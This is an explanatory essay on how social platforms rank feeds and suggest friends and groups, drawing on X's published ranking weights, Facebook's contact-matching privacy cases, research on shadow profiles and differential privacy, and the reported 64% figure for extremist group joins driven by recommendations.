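In 2023 Twitter described Real Graph, a model that predicts how likely two users are to engage with each other. Twitter used it mainly after one person had followed another. The higher the score between a user and an author, the more of that author's posts the user saw. Twitter called Real Graph the most important component in ranking posts from followed accounts, which made up about half of the main feed. Someone who accepted a follow suggestion might therefore see many of the new account's posts or almost none, depending on the score Real Graph then gave the pair.

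*Insights into Twitter Recommendation System* (2023), a blogger's guide to the code, reported that almost every later recommendation step used the Real Graph score as a feature. The guide is unreliable on how the score was calculated, because it calls the model a logistic regression but says its algorithm is XGBoost, which usually combines many decision trees.

Twitter ranked the posts it had gathered using a neural network that predicted the probability of ten kinds of response. Twitter then multiplied each probability by a weight and added the results. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, no major social platform had published such a formula before.

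X still listed Real Graph in its description of that code after the company changed its name. The same list includes a service that recommends accounts to follow and supplies posts from them, so an account's posts could appear in someone's feed before that person followed it.

X's newer code works differently. In its notes for the release of May 2026, X describes a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, adapted from Grok-1. The notes don't mention Real Graph, and X writes that it has removed every feature its engineers had designed by hand from the system. The transformer takes the user's history of likes, replies and other actions and predicts 15 responses to each post. One is that the user will follow the author. Four are unfavourable: marking the post "not interested", or muting, blocking or reporting. The score is a weighted sum:

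Score = Σ weight × P(action)

Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, so X lowers the rank of a post that seems likely to provoke them. The same calculation moved C to last place. In this release, X also added Who to Follow as a source for the feed, but the notes don't explain how X ranks the accounts it suggests, so we can't assume that it subtracts predicted blocks there too.

X published the working weights on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's (2026) article for the Russian site SecurityLab, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. According to the headline, copying a link to a post is worth 40 times as much as a like. The weights have since changed several times. Mick's thread on X, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, lists the weight for "not interested" as −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in the latest release.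 The first two changes each strengthened the penalty by exactly 10%, which suggests that somebody at X chose a round amount.

However, a weight matters only relative to the others. Mick gives the latest weight of a like as 0.708, so one expected "not interested" now cancels about 79 expected likes. Another reading of the code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, gives a lower value in its title. If a like had that weight in August, one "not interested" cancelled about 86 likes at the time, and the penalty has since become slightly weaker relative to likes even though its own weight has grown.

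Experts disagree about how much these releases reveal. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argued that a release of X's code was not very meaningful because the data behind the model remained unclear. The August release addressed part of that criticism. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, as saying that outsiders can run some of the systems, including the ranker. Several readers replied that nobody outside X can check whether the site runs the same code. Even so, published weights let outsiders argue about whether a block should count for more, which they can't do with People You May Know.

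### Models that read profiles

X's transformer belongs to the same family as language models, but it is trained on a record of actions. In the LinkedIn system that Shangguan and colleagues described, a language model processes the text of members' profiles, which can carry information that fixed fields miss. For example, a nurse may write that she hopes to move into medical software. A model that can interpret the sentence may suggest people who have made that move, even if she has no links to any of them.

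Profile text can lead to biased suggestions. A profile contains a name and often a school, a club or a place of worship, and a model can infer a person's sex, ethnic origin or religion from these even if engineers remove the fields that state them. Training on clicks adds to the problem. If members are less likely to open the profiles of recruiters with foreign names, the model can improve its predictions by giving those recruiters lower scores.

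LinkedIn's randomised test could not rule this out, because it measured clicks and subscriptions. When clicks reflect prejudice, a model that copies the prejudice may do better on such a test. To isolate the effect of the name, an auditor would have to compare the scores of profiles that are identical except for the name. The auditor would also have to check how often real members of each group are suggested, which could catch bias that enters through schools, workplaces or the network itself.

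### Whether a click shows what someone wants

People click for many reasons. A man may open a former girlfriend's profile because he is curious, jealous or afraid that she has moved nearby. A model that treats the click as interest will suggest her again. Meta has acknowledged a similar problem with posts. Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, wrote in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) that no single prediction is "a perfect gauge" of whether a post is valuable to someone. Meta therefore combines many predictions, including some based on users' answers to surveys.

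Defenders of engagement prediction can argue that platforms have better evidence than clicks for judging friend suggestions. Sending a request takes more commitment than opening a profile, and acceptance shows that the other person agreed. Platforms can also look at what happens afterwards. A patent application, *Incorporating Contextual Information In Large-scale Personalized Follow Recommendations*, proposes one model to predict whether a member will follow a suggested account and another to predict how much the member will engage with what that account publishes, then combines the two scores. This would favor accounts that members keep reading over accounts they readily follow but then ignore.

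Such a model needs records of what people did after following an account. *Techniques For Improving Downstream Utility In Making Follow Recommendations*, another patent application, describes showing suggestions to randomly selected members, noting which ones they accept, and recording how much and in what ways they engage with each newly followed account over time. Choosing members at random keeps the most active users from dominating the data. Both applications are only proposals, and neither contains evidence that users were happier with the results.

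Later interaction is better evidence than a click because it can distinguish a friend from a name that someone added and forgot. But it takes weeks to collect, and it favours people who post a lot. A user may care more about an aunt who posts once a year than about a colleague who posts every morning, but the user has far more chances to respond to the colleague.

Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of whether someone wanted the connection, because people accept some requests out of politeness or to avoid awkwardness. An employee may feel unable to refuse a request from her manager, and the platform will record her acceptance as a success.

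Later interaction is least reliable as a sign of a good suggestion when the possible harm is greatest. Two people who exchange 200 messages may be falling in love or having a vicious argument, or one of them may be an adult deceiving a child. A model that only counts messages would treat all three as good matches. Blocks and reports help to tell these cases apart, but people who are being deceived have no reason to use either until they discover the deception. Surveys have the same limit, although they can reveal that someone regrets a friendship that looks active. A better measure of engagement can therefore improve ordinary suggestions a good deal, but a platform still needs a separate estimate of harm.

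## Privacy: uploaded contacts, non-users and unwanted disclosure

Phone address books are some of the best evidence of who knows whom. Platforms often ask new users to upload their contacts to find people they already know. Users who agree also hand over the names, phone numbers and email addresses of people whom nobody has asked for permission. TikTok, for example, lets users sync their phone contacts to find accounts. Facebook's method is better documented because Canada's privacy regulator investigated it after a data breach in 2013.

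### How an address book becomes a suggestion

Until April 2012, Facebook only checked whether an uploaded email address belonged to a registered account. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Facebook agrees to stop using non-users’ personal information in users’ address books* (2018) gives the example of Mark, who joins Facebook with his Gmail address. Jeanne uploads his Yahoo address, which he has never given to Facebook. Facebook finds no account with that address, so it offers to invite Mark to join a site he already uses.

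To avoid such mistakes, Facebook's engineers began to match details across address books. Suppose Mark never gave Facebook his Yahoo address, but a third user, Steve, uploaded it together with Mark's other address. Facebook can then infer that both belong to Mark, and it shows Jeanne a button to add him as a friend. For each uploaded number or address, the company kept a list of the users who had uploaded it, along with any other details that seemed to belong to the same person.

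A platform with such records can also connect two people who have never stored each other's details. Suppose two patients see the same psychiatrist:

1. The first patient uploads his address book. The platform's record for the psychiatrist's number now lists him.
2. The second patient uploads hers, and the same record now lists them both.
3. The platform treats the shared number like a mutual friend, so each patient becomes a candidate for the other.
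4. If the ranking model scores the pair highly, each patient sees the other's name and photograph.

Adamic–Adar would give a high score to a connection between two patients who both uploaded their psychiatrist's number, because few people have that number. The number of possible disclosures also grows quickly as more patients upload it, since 40 patients form 780 pairs.

Both patients agreed to share their address books to find friends, but not to let a stranger discover that they see a psychiatrist. The psychiatrist had not agreed to share anything. Facebook did tell people who uploaded contacts that it might use them "to generate suggestions for you or others", but a patient would have had to realise that "others" could include anyone who had stored the same number to foresee this result.

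According to Gizmodo, Facebook's engineers at first avoided suggestions that relied only on "two hops" through a contact book, in keeping with their rule about the mistress and the wife. Kashmir Hill, who wrote Gizmodo's account, suspects that Facebook later dropped this precaution. In 2017 it suggested that she friend Rebecca Porter, a great-aunt she had never heard of from an estranged part of her family. None of the relatives who connected them used Facebook. Hill found that Porter and Hill's stepmother, who was Hill's Facebook friend, both had contact details for another member of the Porter family. This would explain the suggestion, but Facebook never confirmed it.

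### The psychiatrist's patients

The psychiatrist in the example is based on a real one, whom Hill calls Lisa in Splinter's *Facebook recommended that this psychiatrist's patients friend each other* (2016). In the summer of 2015, Lisa noticed that Facebook was suggesting her patients to her as friends. A week later one of them, a snowboarder in his thirties, showed her his own suggestions, which included a 70-year-old man with a walker and someone with cerebral palsy. He guessed that they were her patients too. Lisa recognised some of them, but she couldn't tell him so without breaching their confidentiality. Another patient learned the full name of someone she had seen in the office lift when that person appeared in her suggestions. Lisa's patients included people with HIV, people who had attempted suicide and women in violent relationships.

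All this rests on Lisa's account, because confidentiality also prevented her from putting Hill in touch with the patients. The cause is even less certain. Lisa had not uploaded her contacts, but she found that she had at some point given Facebook her mobile number. Hill guessed that the patients had uploaded phone contacts that included Lisa's number, but nobody checked. A Facebook spokesperson told Hill that the company didn't have enough information to explain the suggestions, and Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook would neither confirm nor deny that the phone number was the source.

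Hill's guess is still the best available explanation for why Facebook suggested patients to one another when they had almost nothing in common except their doctor. Their uploaded contacts would have been enough to connect them, and Lisa's registered number would explain why Facebook also suggested them to her.

Lisa blamed location. She had logged into Facebook at her office, and Facebook had recently told Hill that it used the location of people's phones to suggest friends. The company confirmed this on a Friday and again the following Monday, then withdrew the confirmation that night, according to Splinter's *Facebook changes story, now says phone location not used to recommend friends*. It later said it had run a four-week test at the end of 2015, using city-level location to rank people it had already chosen as candidates, and that some staff didn't know the test had ended. In Splinter's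 *Facebook says it did 'a test' last year using people's locations* (2016), a spokesperson added that the company also did not use internet addresses or Wi-Fi access points to suggest friends.

If that account is accurate, the test can't explain what happened to Lisa's patients. The test began months after they saw the suggestions, and knowing which town people live in would not distinguish a psychiatrist's patients from their neighbours. But Facebook's spokespeople had twice confirmed a practice that the company then denied, so its later statements about the feature are weak evidence unless someone outside the company can check them.

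### The sex worker and her clients

*How Facebook Outs Sex Workers* (Hill, Gizmodo, 2017) opens with a case whose cause was even harder to find. A Californian sex worker, whom the article calls Leila, had joined Facebook under her legal name with an academic email address. She used a different name, email address and phone number for work and had given Facebook none of them, but it still suggested some of her regular clients as friends.

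Leila feared that Facebook had also shown her account, with her real name, to the clients, but Hill did not establish that it had. Other sex workers in private support groups told Leila that the same thing had happened to them.

Leila suspected that Facebook had taken contact details from other apps on her phone, or had detected that her phone and her clients' phones were often in the same place. Facebook denied doing either. It had also told Hill that People You May Know used more than 100 signals, so its denial still left many other possible signals.

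Address-book matching is one possible explanation. If a single acquaintance had saved both of Leila's phone numbers under one name and uploaded them, Facebook could have linked her two identities, just as Steve's address book linked Mark's two addresses. There is no evidence that anyone did this. Leila had no way to find out, and she couldn't have prevented it by being careful with her own phone.

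Ela Darling, a performer in pornographic films, said Facebook suggested her private account, which was under her legal name, to her fans. Some of them harassed her and tried to track down her family, so she deleted the account. She kept her public account, but every few weeks she searched Facebook for relatives who had joined and blocked them, because she didn't want a 15-year-old cousin to find it.

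Some people learned of the disclosure from the person they feared. A woman Gizmodo calls Flora went on one date with a man she met through an app and told him only her nickname. He harassed her by text for months. About a year after the date, he wrote that he now knew her real name because Facebook had suggested her to him. In another case, a husband realised his wife had resumed an old affair when the other man began to appear among his friend suggestions.

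Platforms can make harmful suggestions without using uploaded contacts. In 2015 the poet Kevin Kantor described Facebook suggesting the man who had raped him as someone he should know. The two had three mutual friends, so Facebook could have made the suggestion from its own network alone.

Facebook's response to Hill's article on sex workers was confused. The company refused to offer a general opt-out, but a spokesperson said users could stay out of People You May Know by choosing to receive friend requests from "No one". The company retracted this a day after the article was published. Most users didn't have that option, and choosing it didn't hide those who did. The spokesperson later wrote to Hill, "We fell short here, and we will do better."

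These cases show that unwanted disclosure can be serious, but not how common it is. People contact a reporter when a suggestion alarms them, and some alarming suggestions may be coincidences. Only Facebook had the data to count how often it suggested people whose only connection was an uploaded phone number, and how often those users then blocked each other.

### What Facebook stored about people who had not joined

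A shadow profile can consist of contact details that a platform has collected from other people, or of personal traits that it could infer from them. The 2013 breach showed that Facebook collected such contact details. For about a year, users who downloaded their own data could receive extra phone numbers and email addresses that Facebook had matched to their contacts, because a coding error had stored these with the details the users had uploaded themselves.

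The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that about 1.1 million downloads contained at least one extra detail. Facebook notified some 6 million users that it had disclosed their information. It had also released about 14 million numbers and addresses that it couldn't connect to any user. Facebook told the regulator that in more than 99% of the downloads, no more than two other people had received the extra detail, and that it had detected no misuse.

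A year before the breach came to light, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada had found no evidence that Facebook kept profiles of non-users. It had investigated after three people who had never joined Facebook complained that their invitations showed the names and photographs of users, many of whom they knew. The Office's *Facebook didn’t get non-members’ consent to use email addresses to suggest friends* (2012) explains that Facebook looked for users who had uploaded the non-user's email address, had already invited that person to join or to attend an event, or had tagged them in a photo.

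The regulator decided that Facebook needed the non-user's consent to do this and had not obtained it. But it accepted an opt-out in later emails, because an email address is not usually sensitive and only the person who received the invitation would see the suggestions. Facebook had argued that asking permission first would sharply reduce the number of new members. The regulator's reasoning would not apply to Lisa's patients, because each of them appeared in somebody else's suggestions rather than in an invitation that only one person reads.

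The regulator's two reports are consistent because Facebook changed its matching process in April 2012, two months after the earlier report. By the time of the breach, Facebook was storing non-users' details outside the address books they came from and matching those details with one another. The regulator found in 2018 that non-users had not validly consented. The notice in Facebook's invitations was vague and came after the company had processed the address, and non-users whom no user invited would never receive it.

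Facebook agreed to stop keeping matched details for people it could not identify as users. It had already replaced the stored addresses with hashes, which are codes calculated from them. Hashing makes an accidental disclosure less harmful but does not prevent matching, because the same address always produces the same code. The non-users' original details also stayed in the address books of the people who had uploaded them.

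The regulator was more lenient about Facebook's handling of its own users' data. It accepted that users would expect the company to use contact information for friend suggestions, so it found no breach of the consent rule. But it found that Facebook had not been open enough about combining one person's details from many address books, and Facebook agreed to revise its notices.

### What a platform could infer about them

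Contact details can also reveal traits, because people tend to resemble their friends. Suppose that 60% of a married person's friends are married, compared with 30% of an unmarried person's, and that half of all adults are married. A platform sees a non-user's number in one married user's address book. The odds that the non-user is married are now 2 to 1, or 67%. If five users have uploaded the number and four of them are married, the odds become:

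(0.6⁴ × 0.4) / (0.3⁴ × 0.7) ≈ 9.1

The probability is about 90%. The calculation is invented and treats the five friends as independent, which real friends rarely are, but it shows how a platform could become fairly confident about someone who has given it no information.

Garcia (2017), *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, tested this idea on data from Friendster, a social network that had closed. For each date in the network's growth, the study treated people who had not yet joined as non-users. It predicted their relationship status and sexual orientation from what their friends on the site had disclosed, then checked the predictions against what those people entered when they joined. Friendster's own friendship links stood in for uploaded contacts.

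The data came from a public archive. Garcia's *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks* describes the sample as the first 20 million users, about 3 million of whom had profiles with public information. Friends resembled one another in ways that made prediction possible. According to Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*, for example, married people tended to have married friends, while gay men were more likely than others to be friends with gay men and also tended to have many women friends.

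Garcia's predictions improved as the network grew and as more users shared their contacts. A given rise in sharing also helped prediction more in a large network than in a small one. This increases the privacy risk for people who stay off a popular platform, because each new user who uploads an address book adds to what the platform could infer about them from other users' contacts.

An earlier study, *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014), used more than 3 million accounts to predict sexual orientation. Gizmodo reported an accuracy of 60%, compared with 5% for guessing. At that accuracy, a platform would mislabel about two in five people. A wrong label can also do harm, for instance to someone whose family or government punishes homosexuality.

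Garcia later applied the method to where people live. He and his colleagues took a random sample of 1,017 Twitter users and examined the people each user had exchanged replies with. They predicted each user's location from friends who were on Twitter before the user joined and had used its mobile app, which the researchers took as a sign that these friends had shared their contacts. The predictions were far better than chance, and the error was smaller for users with more such friends.

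Platforms could also infer which non-members know each other. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) used the friendships between members and the members' email contacts outside the network to predict a substantial share of the relationships between pairs of non-members who had a contact in common. A platform that did this could have suggestions ready before either person signed up.

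None of these studies shows that any platform keeps profiles of non-users' traits. The researchers worked with archived or public data and never saw a company's internal records. Sarigol and colleagues wrote that they had no evidence such profiles exist, and Garcia told Science News that his results did not show platforms were creating them. He also kept his predictions weak so that nobody could use his method to build such profiles.

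The accuracy may not carry over to permanent non-users either. Everyone in Garcia's test eventually joined Friendster, and people who join a site may resemble their friends there more than people who never do. Address books are also less selective than friend lists. They include plumbers, landlords and former colleagues, whose marital status is very little help in predicting anyone else's.

### Why accurate suggestions reveal links

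Friend suggestions would still reveal hidden relationships if a platform stopped using address books. Suppose a woman hides her friend list, and a stranger persuades her to accept a friend request. If she is the stranger's only friend, anyone suggested to the stranger because of a mutual friend must be a friend of hers. The stranger can use these suggestions to reconstruct part of her hidden list.

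Machanavajjhala, Korolova and Das Sarma (2011), in *Personalized Social Recommendations*, asked whether any algorithm could make good suggestions from a network without giving away its links. They used a strict standard called differential privacy. Take a network G and a second network G′ that is identical except for one link, which doesn't involve the person receiving the suggestion. An algorithm R is differentially private if, for every set S of possible suggestions:

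Pr[R(G) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R(G′) ∈ S]

Pr means probability, and the inequality must also hold with G and G′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much a suggestion can reveal. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing a link can change the probability of any suggestion by at most about 11%. If ε is 1, the probability can change by a factor of up to 2.7, and if ε is 3, by a factor of up to about 20. For Lisa's patients, the hidden link would be the fact that one patient had her number. Under a small ε, Facebook would have been almost as likely to suggest that patient to the snowboarder without the link, so the snowboarder could have concluded very little from the suggestion.

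They defined accuracy as the average quality of the suggestions divided by the quality of the best one available. If the best candidate shares ten friends with the user and the algorithm's suggestions share four on average, its accuracy is 0.4.

Accuracy and privacy conflict because a few changes to the network can turn the worst candidate into the best one. If a user has ten friends, linking a total stranger to all ten would give the stranger more friends in common with her than almost anyone else has, and an accurate algorithm would then have to suggest the stranger. Under the privacy guarantee, each new link can multiply the stranger's probability of being suggested by at most e^ε, so ten links can multiply it by at most e^(10ε). But on a network of n people, most strangers must start with a probability of about 1/n or less. The algorithm can therefore be accurate after the change only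 if e^(10ε) is roughly as large as n.

For a user with d friends, this gives an approximate rule for suggestions based on mutual friends:

ε ≥ (ln n) / d

On a network of 400 million people, ln n is about 19.8. A user with 150 friends could in principle get reasonably accurate suggestions with an ε of about 0.13, which protects privacy well. A user with ten friends would need an ε of about 2, which lets a single link change the probability of a suggestion sevenfold. Machanavajjhala and colleagues also calculated that, on a network of that size, no algorithm with an ε of 0.1 can guarantee an accuracy above 0.46 if 150 links must change to make a poor candidate the best one and about 100 candidates are nearly as good as the best.

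They then tested two private methods on real networks. One adds random noise to every candidate's score and suggests whoever comes out highest. The other, the exponential mechanism, picks a candidate at random but favors those with high scores. Suppose each extra mutual friend multiplies a candidate's chance by e, or about 2.7. Someone with ten mutual friends is then about 22,000 times as likely to be suggested as any one stranger with none. But if there are a million such strangers, the algorithm will still suggest one of them 98% of the time.

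The two methods performed almost identically. The table shows results for the exponential mechanism when it ranked people by mutual friends, and the limit for any private method. The Wikipedia network had 7,115 people, linked by votes in elections for site administrators, and the Twitter sample had 96,403.

| Network | ε | Result of the exponential mechanism | Limit for any private method |
|---|---|---|---|
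| Wikipedia | 0.5 | 60% of users below 0.1 accuracy | At least 50% below 0.4 |
| Wikipedia | 1 | 45% below 0.1 | At least 30% below 0.4 |
| Twitter | 1 | 98% below 0.01 | At least 95% below 0.03 |
| Twitter | 3 | More than 95% below 0.1 | At least 79% below 0.3 |

Users with few links fared worst, and Machanavajjhala and colleagues pointed out that these users need suggestions most. A platform that adopted this standard would give a newcomer with ten friends nearly random suggestions, while a well-connected user might hardly notice the difference. Platforms built these features largely to keep newcomers, so they have a strong commercial reason not to adopt it.

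The limit covers any algorithm that scores people only by their links and meets a few reasonable conditions, such as giving better candidates a higher chance of being suggested. A newer method can come closer to the limit but can't exceed it. Replacing a count of mutual friends with a graph neural network doesn't by itself avoid the limit, because the network's embeddings also depend on who is linked to whom. To do better, engineers can accept a larger ε or use facts that people have chosen to publish, such as their employer or school.

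Platforms can also protect only some of the links. Machanavajjhala and colleagues treated every link as secret and suggested that later work might consider networks where only some are. This would suit social platforms well, since many friendships are already public. If a platform computed suggestions from public friendships alone, they would reveal nothing directly about anyone's address book, and most established users would still get good suggestions. But newcomers who had uploaded their contacts to find their friends would get much worse ones.

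The theorem is also a limited guide to everyday harm. It concerns a single suggestion, and a platform that shows ten will usually reveal more. But differential privacy protects against an observer who already knows every other link in the network, and Flora's date and the snowboarder knew far less. A platform could make disclosures like the ones they saw much rarer without meeting that standard, but it couldn't promise the same protection to everyone.

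### What users can do about it

Dismissing a suggestion is the easiest control to use but the least useful for privacy, because it does not hide the user from others. By the time she dismisses it, she has also seen the other person's name and photograph.

Limiting friend requests to friends of friends does more, because it also limits who sees the user as a suggestion. It would probably have protected Lisa's patients from one another if they had no Facebook friends in common, but it would not have helped Kantor, who had three mutual friends with the man who raped him. The setting also blocks requests from strangers whom a user might want to hear from.

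A user can also refuse to upload her contacts, or delete them later. Facebook warned that it would upload deleted contacts again if continuous uploading was still on. Refusing protects the people in her address book more than it protects her. Lisa had refused, but her patients' own phones probably exposed them anyway.

A user can keep her number from being uploaded only if everyone who has it also refuses to upload their contacts. Suppose 100 people have her number and each has a 5% chance of uploading their contacts. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Hill told PBS NewsHour that people can't remove their details from the address books of everyone they have ever given them to.

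Facebook long refused even to show users the details it had collected about them this way, arguing that the details belonged to the people who had uploaded them. Canada's regulator rejected this argument because Facebook could show a user which addresses it had linked to her without revealing who had supplied them. In 2018 Facebook agreed to answer requests for matched details and to delete incorrect matches. This lets users correct errors, but a correct match may also put a user in danger.

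Uploaded contact details could also be used for advertising. In an example that the digital rights group EFF took from Hill's reporting, a user uploaded a friend's phone number that Facebook did not already have, and about a month later advertisers could use it to target the friend. A company that earns money from such details has less reason to make them easy to remove.

People whom disclosure could harm most have therefore relied on workarounds. Lisa's medical community began advising worried patients to leave their phones in the car during appointments, which would not prevent suggestions based on numbers already stored in the phones. A sex toy reviewer recommended using a profile photo that doesn't show one's face. A separate phone number for sensitive contacts can help, but only until someone saves it in the same contact entry as the usual number.

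A platform could prevent many of these disclosures by using uploaded contacts to suggest two people to each other only if each had the other's number. Lisa's patients presumably didn't have one another's numbers, so Facebook would have had no reason to suggest them to each other. The rule would also block some good suggestions, such as those between old classmates when only one had kept the other's number. It would not have protected Flora if she had saved her harasser's number to recognise his messages.

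## Suggesting groups and discussions, and the growth of extremist groups

Platforms suggest groups using much of the same information they use to suggest people. Researchers have paid most attention to how many of a user's friends already belong to the group.

### What predicts joining a group

Before he ran People You May Know at Facebook, Lars Backstrom studied this question at Cornell University. Backstrom, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2006), in *Group Formation in Large Social Networks*, used data from LiveJournal, a blogging site with almost 10 million members, who could declare friends and join communities. They compared two snapshots of the site about a month apart. For each number of friends, k, they calculated:

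P(k) = (non-members with k friends in a community who joined it) / (all non-members with k friends in a community)

The calculation counted each user once for every community in which they had friends, for a total of about half a billion user-community pairs.

The chance of joining, P(k), kept rising with the number of friends, k, but more and more slowly. The curve was close to P(k) = a log k + b, where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling therefore added about the same amount, so going from 10 friends to 20 raised the chance about as much as going from 5 to 10. The second friend was an exception, because users with two friends in a community were more than twice as likely to join as users with one. Computer scientists' chance of starting to publish at a conference rose with the number of their co-authors who had already published there, along a curve of the same shape.

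Many theories of how behaviour spreads assume a threshold, where friends have little effect until enough of them have joined, and the chance of joining then rises rapidly. LiveJournal had no such threshold apart from the jump at the second friend. Joining was also rare however many friends a user had in a community, and even those with 50 had less than a 2.5% chance of joining it that month.

Among users with three, four or five friends in a community, the chance of joining also rose with the share of pairs of those friends who were friends with each other. Four friends form six pairs, for example, so if three of those pairs are friends, the share is 0.5. Backstrom and colleagues suggested that a newcomer whose friends all know each other can expect more support, and that this trust matters more than the several independent reasons to join that a user gets from friends who don't know each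 other.

To see how well such facts predict individual decisions, they looked at 875 communities and every non-member who had at least one friend in them. Of about 17 million possible joins, 14,488 happened within a month, or one in 1,180. Predictions based only on the number of friends in the community ranked a real join above a non-join 69% of the time. Adding the structure of the friendships and the community's activity raised this to 76%. The sample left out communities that started with more than 1,000 members, so the result may not apply to the largest groups.

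None of this proves that people join groups because their friends did. Two friends who both like chess may join a chess group independently, and the snapshots did not record whether users knew that their friends belonged. A platform can still use the pattern to predict who will join, whether or not friends influence each other. If three school friends join a militia group, a fourth who knows all three becomes one of its most likely recruits, and a system trained on such data would suggest the group to him.

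Among 13,570 LiveJournal communities with at least 100 members, those with many sets of three members who were all friends grew more slowly over four months. Outsiders may have found these communities cliquish, or the communities may have stopped recruiting first, leaving existing members to befriend one another. *The Life and Death of Online Groups*, a study of several thousand small social networks on the Ning platform, criticised earlier research for treating growth mainly as something that spreads between friends, which made some of the earlier findings hard to explain.

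### Who enters a discussion and who returns

A user can also take part in a group by commenting on a single thread. In *Characterizing and Curating Conversation Threads*, Backstrom, Kleinberg and colleagues (2013) studied threads on Facebook and on the pages where Wikipedia's editors talk to each other. They predicted how long a thread would become and whether someone who had commented would comment again. A platform can use the first prediction to choose which threads to show, and the second to decide whether to keep notifying a commenter about a thread.

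Most long threads on Facebook were either a back-and-forth between a few people or a series of single comments from many people, such as congratulations on a friend's engagement. The order in which people made the first five comments was therefore a good predictor of how the thread would continue. The first commenter returned 55% of the time after taking turns with the post's author, but only 5.6% of the time when the first five comments came from five different people.

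With this and other information, the model ranked a commenter who returned above one who didn't 81% of the time after five comments, and 86% after nine. On Wikipedia, it was right only 64% of the time. A model that used words from the original post was right about 52% of the time on Facebook, barely better than chance. But that model used only 50 selected terms, so this result doesn't show that a discussion's subject is unimportant.

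The best predictor of thread length was how quickly the first five comments arrived. This alone predicted whether a thread would reach eight comments with a score of 70%, compared with 73% for all the information together. But quick replies and turn-taking are as common in quarrels as in good conversations.

More recent models also use each user's past posts. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) addresses a related problem, predicting which comments will change a reader's mind. A profile built from the reader's earlier posts was more useful than the preceding comments in the thread. Adding it to those comments raised the best model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.27 to 0.36. Persuasion is different from participation, but the result suggests that a platform with a long record of someone's posts has information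 that the thread lacks.

Meta's *Facebook Groups Feed AI system*, updated in March 2025, describes how Facebook predicts both first and return visits to threads in groups. The feed includes posts from groups the user hasn't joined, so she may read an argument in a group before she has considered joining it. Facebook narrows the eligible posts to about 200 and estimates, among other things, whether she will read the comments, react, hide the post or join the group after seeing it. One signal for engagement is how many posts she has commented on, out of those she has seen.

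How much a platform values comments affects which threads it shows. In 2018, according to CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*, Facebook's main feed gave a post one point for a like and 15 for a comment. Users who complained about a post in the comments didn't realise they were helping it. Facebook later reduced the value of an "angry" reaction from five points to 1.5 and then, in September 2020, to zero.

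### How Meta chooses groups to suggest

Meta's *Facebook Suggested Groups AI system*, also updated in March 2025, divides the process into three steps:

1. Facebook gathers public and private groups that may interest the user. They can include groups her friends have joined and groups related to topics or products she has recently engaged with.
2. It removes groups that don't meet its Community Standards, applies filters for location and language, and drops groups with few members.
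3. It scores the rest, using factors such as how well a group matches the user's past behaviour, how often people join it and how many members it has.

The scores rely on several predictions about the user. Facebook estimates whether she will join a group by considering how many groups she already belongs to, how many of them were active in the past day, and how similar she is to the group's members. It predicts whether she will skip the group from how many she has skipped before, and whether she will comment there from how many comments she has written. It also predicts whether she will dismiss the suggestion.

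With signals like these, someone who joins groups readily and comments a lot gets high scores for many groups, including ones that want angry and active members. Counting recent joins also creates a feedback loop, since a group that grows quickly gets a better score, appears in more suggestions and grows further.

Facebook removes harmful groups before it ranks the rest, but it can only remove those it detects. A group can stay within the written rules while its members persuade each other that an election was stolen or that their neighbours are enemies. If such a group passes the filter, none of the published signals would lower its score for spreading such beliefs unless users skip or dismiss it.

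### The 64% figure

The best-known figure on group suggestions comes from a 2016 internal Facebook presentation, reported in the Wall Street Journal in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020). According to the presentation, "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". Most of these joins came from the features "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". The presentation's listed author, Facebook researcher and sociologist Monica Lee, also found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups, most of them private or secret.

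The 64% figure is hard to interpret because Horwitz and Seetharaman's article doesn't give the number of groups, the period, the definition of an extremist group or the method of attributing joins. It's also unclear whether the figure covered only Germany, although other employees told the reporters that the problem was not confined to that country. The simplest method of attribution would be to count every join that followed a click on a suggestion, but that would include people who were about to search for the group anyway.

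The figure also counts joins, not people, so a person who joined ten extremist groups would count ten times. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, later incorrectly described it as 64% of the people who joined.

To tell whether Facebook's tools favoured extremist groups, we would need to know what share of joins to groups in general came through the same tools. If the tools produced 64% of joins to extremist groups, suggestions led to 178 joins for every 100 that came by other routes. The table compares this ratio with three invented figures for all groups.

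| Share of all group joins due to suggestions | Suggested joins per 100 others, all groups | Suggested joins per 100 others, extremist groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 150 | 178 | 1.2 |
| 45% | 82 | 178 | 2.2 |
| 30% | 43 | 178 | 4.1 |

In the first row, extremist groups gained little more from suggestions than a gardening group would, but in the last row they gained about four times as much as the gardening group. The article doesn't report the share for all groups, so we can't tell from the 64% figure whether the tools promoted extremist groups more than others.

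The tools could still have caused a lot of growth. Out of 100 extremist joins, 36 happened without a suggestion. If half of the other 64 would have happened anyway, there would have been 68 joins without the tools, so suggestions increased the total by 47%. If none of them would have happened, suggestions nearly tripled it. A platform that promotes all groups equally well will also promote the dangerous ones. Lee's presentation similarly concluded, "Our recommendation systems grow the problem."

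Facebook declined to tell the reporters how it had dealt with the problem. A spokeswoman said that the company had learned a lot since 2016 and had built a strong team to limit harmful content. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had said in February 2020 that Facebook tried not to recommend groups that broke its rules or were polarising.

Another internal team, Common Ground, found that some groups, often devoted to hobbies, brought people from different backgrounds together constructively. Its documents included a proposal to suggest a wider range of groups than users would normally come across. In 2018 the team warned that its ideas might reduce engagement and described some of them as "antigrowth". Facebook later disbanded the team.

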